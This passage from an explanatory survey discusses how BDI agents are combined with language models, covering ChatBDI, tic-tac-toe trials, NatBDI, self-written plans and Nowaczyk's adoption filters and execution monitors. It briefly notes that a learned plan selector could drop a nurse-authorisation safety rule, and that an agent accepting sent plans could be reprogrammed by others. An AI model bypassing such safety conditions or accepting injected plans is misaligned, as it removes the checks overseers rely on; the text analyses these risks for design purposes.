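Replacing context conditions with learned trees can also remove restrictions that are unrelated to whether a plan succeeds. The robot's plan for fetching a sedative requires a nurse's authorisation. If authorisation makes no difference to whether the robot reaches the cupboard and returns with the drug, the tree will learn to ignore it. Designers can avoid this by keeping their own condition as a strict test and using the tree only to choose among plans that pass. This prevents the agent from learning to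 bypass a safety rule, but also from discovering that a condition was too strict.

The survey describes later systems that select plans by learning the expected reward of each one through trial and error, including a system for unmanned aircraft. Other systems change the plans themselves. Guerra-Hernández and colleagues, for example, used decision trees to improve plans that had failed. The larger shift has been towards language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. Fifty of the 98 surveyed works use one.

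### Translating requests into goals

A language model can let people talk to a BDI agent while leaving decisions to the agent. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe ChatBDI, which does this for existing Jason agents. It first collects each agent's vocabulary, meaning the beliefs, events and conditions in its program. When a user types a sentence, a language model classifies it as a statement, a question or a request. ChatBDI also finds the item closest in meaning in the agent's vocabulary, and the model fills in the details to produce a formal message. If nothing is close enough, ChatBDI tells the user that it did not understand.

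In one example, a user tells an agent called Maria that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. The correct translation gives Maria a belief about the bid. If the model misclassified the statement as a request, an agent with a plan for placing bids could receive the goal of placing one, and the standard interpreter would not check whether the goal was correct.

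The plan library still limits the damage from a garbled request, because the agent can only take kinds of action that someone has written. But it does not prevent errors in the details, such as the amount of a bid, since an agent that can bid 255 euros can probably bid 2,550 as well. A designer could have the agent restate the formal message in words and wait for the user to confirm it, at least for requests that spend money.

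ChatBDI also lets a user ask how an agent would handle an event, and the language model describes the relevant plan in ordinary language. This could help people anticipate what the agent will do, but Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that the model may distort the agent's meaning.

ChatBDI adds these abilities without changing the original code by sending new plans to the agents. These plans are harmless and serve to share vocabulary and report misunderstandings. But an agent that accepts plans this way no longer has a fixed plan library, and anyone else who can send it plans the same way could change what it does.

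The case for translation is strongest when a system's purpose is fluent conversation. *Controlled Yet Natural* adds a language model to a rule-based BDI agent that simulates a child to help train counsellors for a child helpline. With rules alone, the simulated child had limited understanding and little variety in its replies. Trainees who compared the two versions found the one with the language model more believable and had a more positive attitude towards it, though the evidence that it engaged them more was weaker. These results don't show how reliably the agent followed the training scenario.

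### Asking a model during a plan

A designer can also write a plan and leave one of its steps to a language model. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) adds this feature to ASTRA, a language based on AgentSpeak. The program can insert the agent's current beliefs into a question to the model and extract an answer from the reply. In a travel-planning example, four agents suggest an itinerary, add local activities, give language tips and write a summary. The BDI program fixes the order in which the agents work, and the model generates all their text.

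Their tic-tac-toe trials are more revealing because a move can be plainly right or wrong. The BDI program managed the game and used a model only to choose moves. The opponent was a program that always took the first free square.

| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| Model picks a square | Lost consistently, and sometimes picked a square already taken |
| Model picks, then judges its own choice | No better, and sometimes rejected every available move |
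| Model first judges whether it is in a losing position, then picks | At one point won consistently, but began losing again the next day |

These were informal trials of two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both far weaker than current models, which should have little trouble with tic-tac-toe. The overnight change is more worrying, because Collier and colleagues ran the same code on both days. Someone who had read the whole BDI program and watched it win would have wrongly predicted the next day's results.

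The three kinds of error also need different remedies. The agent already stores which squares are full, so one line of code could reject an illegal move, and another could detect when the opponent is about to complete a row. But a designer who kept adding such tests would eventually write a tic-tac-toe program and no longer need the model. When a task is too complicated to program this way, the designer has to decide which mistakes are worth testing for.

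### Letting a model match and write plans

NatBDI uses a language model whenever it chooses a plan. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that developers write the plans in a restricted form of English, and the model judges whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's context condition. If no plan applies, the agent falls back on a policy it learned by trial and error. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science tasks, adding 13 handwritten plans substantially improved on the learned policy alone, with results of up to 98% on some subtasks.

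That is good evidence for keeping a designer's plans, even if only a few. But a reader can no longer tell from the library alone when each plan applies. For example, if the agent believes that water is running down the window, the model has to determine whether this implies that it is raining.

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, go further and have a language model write the plans while the agent runs. Their report, which also gives the NatBDI results, works through a question about the runner Eliud Kipchoge: how many thousand hours would it take to run the distance from the Earth to the Moon, at its closest, at Kipchoge's record marathon pace? The agent proceeds roughly as follows:

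1. The model turns the question into beliefs, such as "task requires computing a ratio", and a goal.
2. It states a test for success, here that the agent has a belief called "final answer".
3. It looks for a suitable plan in the agent's library. If there is none, it writes one, with a condition that each step should bring about.
4. The agent executes the steps in order, running independent ones in parallel, and checks each condition.
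5. If a check fails, the agent makes a new plan, up to a set number of times.

Plans refer to roles such as "numerator" so that the agent can reuse the plans. For example, the agent could also use the plan for Kipchoge to calculate how many days a snail would need to cross the Sahara.

The agent has beliefs, an intention and a plan library, but the model writes or interprets nearly all of them. The check that needs the least computation is mechanical and tests only whether a belief with the right name exists. If the model looked up the Moon's average distance, about 384,400 kilometres, instead of its closest, about 356,400, the agent would calculate a travel time at 21 kilometres an hour of about 18,000 hours instead of 17,000. The answer would be wrong, but every check of this kind would pass because the beliefs would all exist. The loop also includes other kinds of check, but the prompt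 encourages the model to use this one where it can.

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 of the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt, starting with no plans | 9.4% |
| One attempt, starting with plans from another agent | 9.4% |
| Several attempts, with wrong answers used to improve the plan | 13.2% |

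The last figure includes every question that at least one attempt answered correctly, which is two more questions than the others. Lawton and colleagues judged that inherited plans made the agent's reasoning more orderly, but the plans did not improve its score. They identify unreliable web searches and poor use of tools as the main obstacle. A stronger model would probably do much better. Since all three methods used the BDI loop, the results do not show whether the loop helped.

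A program can check a model's plan more thoroughly if the designer has described the actions formally. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses such a program on puzzles about stacking blocks and delivering packages. It accepts a plan only if every action is correctly written, each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and the goal is true at the end. Unlike Lawton and colleagues' least demanding check, the program would catch a plan that produces something with the right name but the wrong content, if the task description distinguishes the two. But it needs the same action descriptions as a symbolic planner, and many people use language models because nobody has written these descriptions.

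### Rules around a generative model

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes keeping BDI's rules of commitment and letting a generative model supply suggestions. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but a separate program must adopt, monitor and revise them. Nowaczyk places controls at three points:

- An adoption filter decides when a proposed goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval.
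- An execution monitor watches for signs that the intention no longer fits, such as an unexpected sensor reading or a failed precondition.
- A reconsideration policy says how often, and in response to what, the agent may plan again.

The main example is an agent that looks after electric vehicles. When a vehicle reports overheating, the model suggests that fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the battery's cells. It proposes fetching more temperature data and running a simulation. If the simulated risk is above a limit, the agent may alert the operator and reduce the vehicle's power, which is reversible. Other parts of the program check that the explanation matches a known type of fault and that each command is permitted and correctly formed. If a check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

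Other proposals divide the work in a similar way. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) keeps the language model separate from the code that controls the sequence of steps, stores memories and runs tools. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) specifies that each intention record a target condition, a priority, when it stays in force, when it ends and the kinds of behaviour it permits. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) would keep such records where several agents can register, monitor and retire them. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that much of the new vocabulary renames ideas from decades of agent research, and that developers should build on that research instead of repeating it.

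Nowaczyk's chapter describes a design but reports no trials of it, though its reasoning can be tested on the vehicle example. Suppose the battery is really overheating because coolant is leaking. The model's explanation is false, but it matches a known type of fault, and all its commands are permitted. The simulation has no information about the leak, so it assumes the cooling system works and puts the risk below the limit. The agent then leaves the vehicle at full power, even though every rule about adopting proposals has been followed.

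The execution monitor might still save the vehicle. If the temperature keeps rising when the simulation predicted that it would fall, the monitor can force the agent to reconsider, because the temperature reading comes from a sensor and not from the model. If the monitor instead relied on the model to judge whether things were going as expected, the original mistake might recur, much as the tic-tac-toe player misjudged its own moves.

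The limits on what the agent may do are more reliable, because they hold even when beliefs are false. The agent cannot send a command it lacks permission to send, even if the model misdiagnoses the battery. These limits restrict generated plans much as the plan library restricted handwritten ones. But they cannot ensure that the agent does enough, and in this case the harm came from leaving the vehicle alone.

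### Does the structure reduce errors or move them?

Lawton and colleagues argue that BDI structure is needed because small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 30 steps without a mistake in only about 4% of attempts (0.9³⁰). This assumes that the model never notices and corrects its own mistakes, but current models often do. The same calculation can still be used to estimate how much an outside check would help.

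Suppose the agent retries a step once whenever a check finds an error, the retry also has a 90% chance of success, and the check never rejects correct work. If the check catches 80% of errors, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and the chance of completing all 30 rises to about 43%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is about 8%. The agent's beliefs, intentions and loop are the same in both cases, so most of the benefit comes from the quality of the check. BDI structure mainly provides convenient places to put one.

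It is less clear that the structure helps a model reason. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) gave a language model a formal description of how beliefs, desires and intentions relate, and tested whether this helped it find contradictions. In two of nine tests, the model found contradictions that it had missed without the description. The improvement was not systematic, and nine tests are too few to estimate how often it would occur.

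A better argument for commitment is that a language model may produce a different plan when it replans, even if nothing has changed. A cautious Tileworld agent, by contrast, could replan after every step and still follow the same route. If an agent that uses a language model keeps its first plan until a stated condition is met, observers can read the plan once and rely on it for longer.

The objection is that the rules depend on the robot's beliefs, and the uncertainty now lies in how those beliefs are formed. With handwritten conditions, the designer chooses which signs of failure can lead a single-minded robot to give up a delivery. If a language model interprets the ward's messages instead, it might turn "the lift is slow today" into the belief that the patient's floor is out of reach. The robot would then follow its commitment rule exactly and give up the delivery, leaving the patient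 without lunch.
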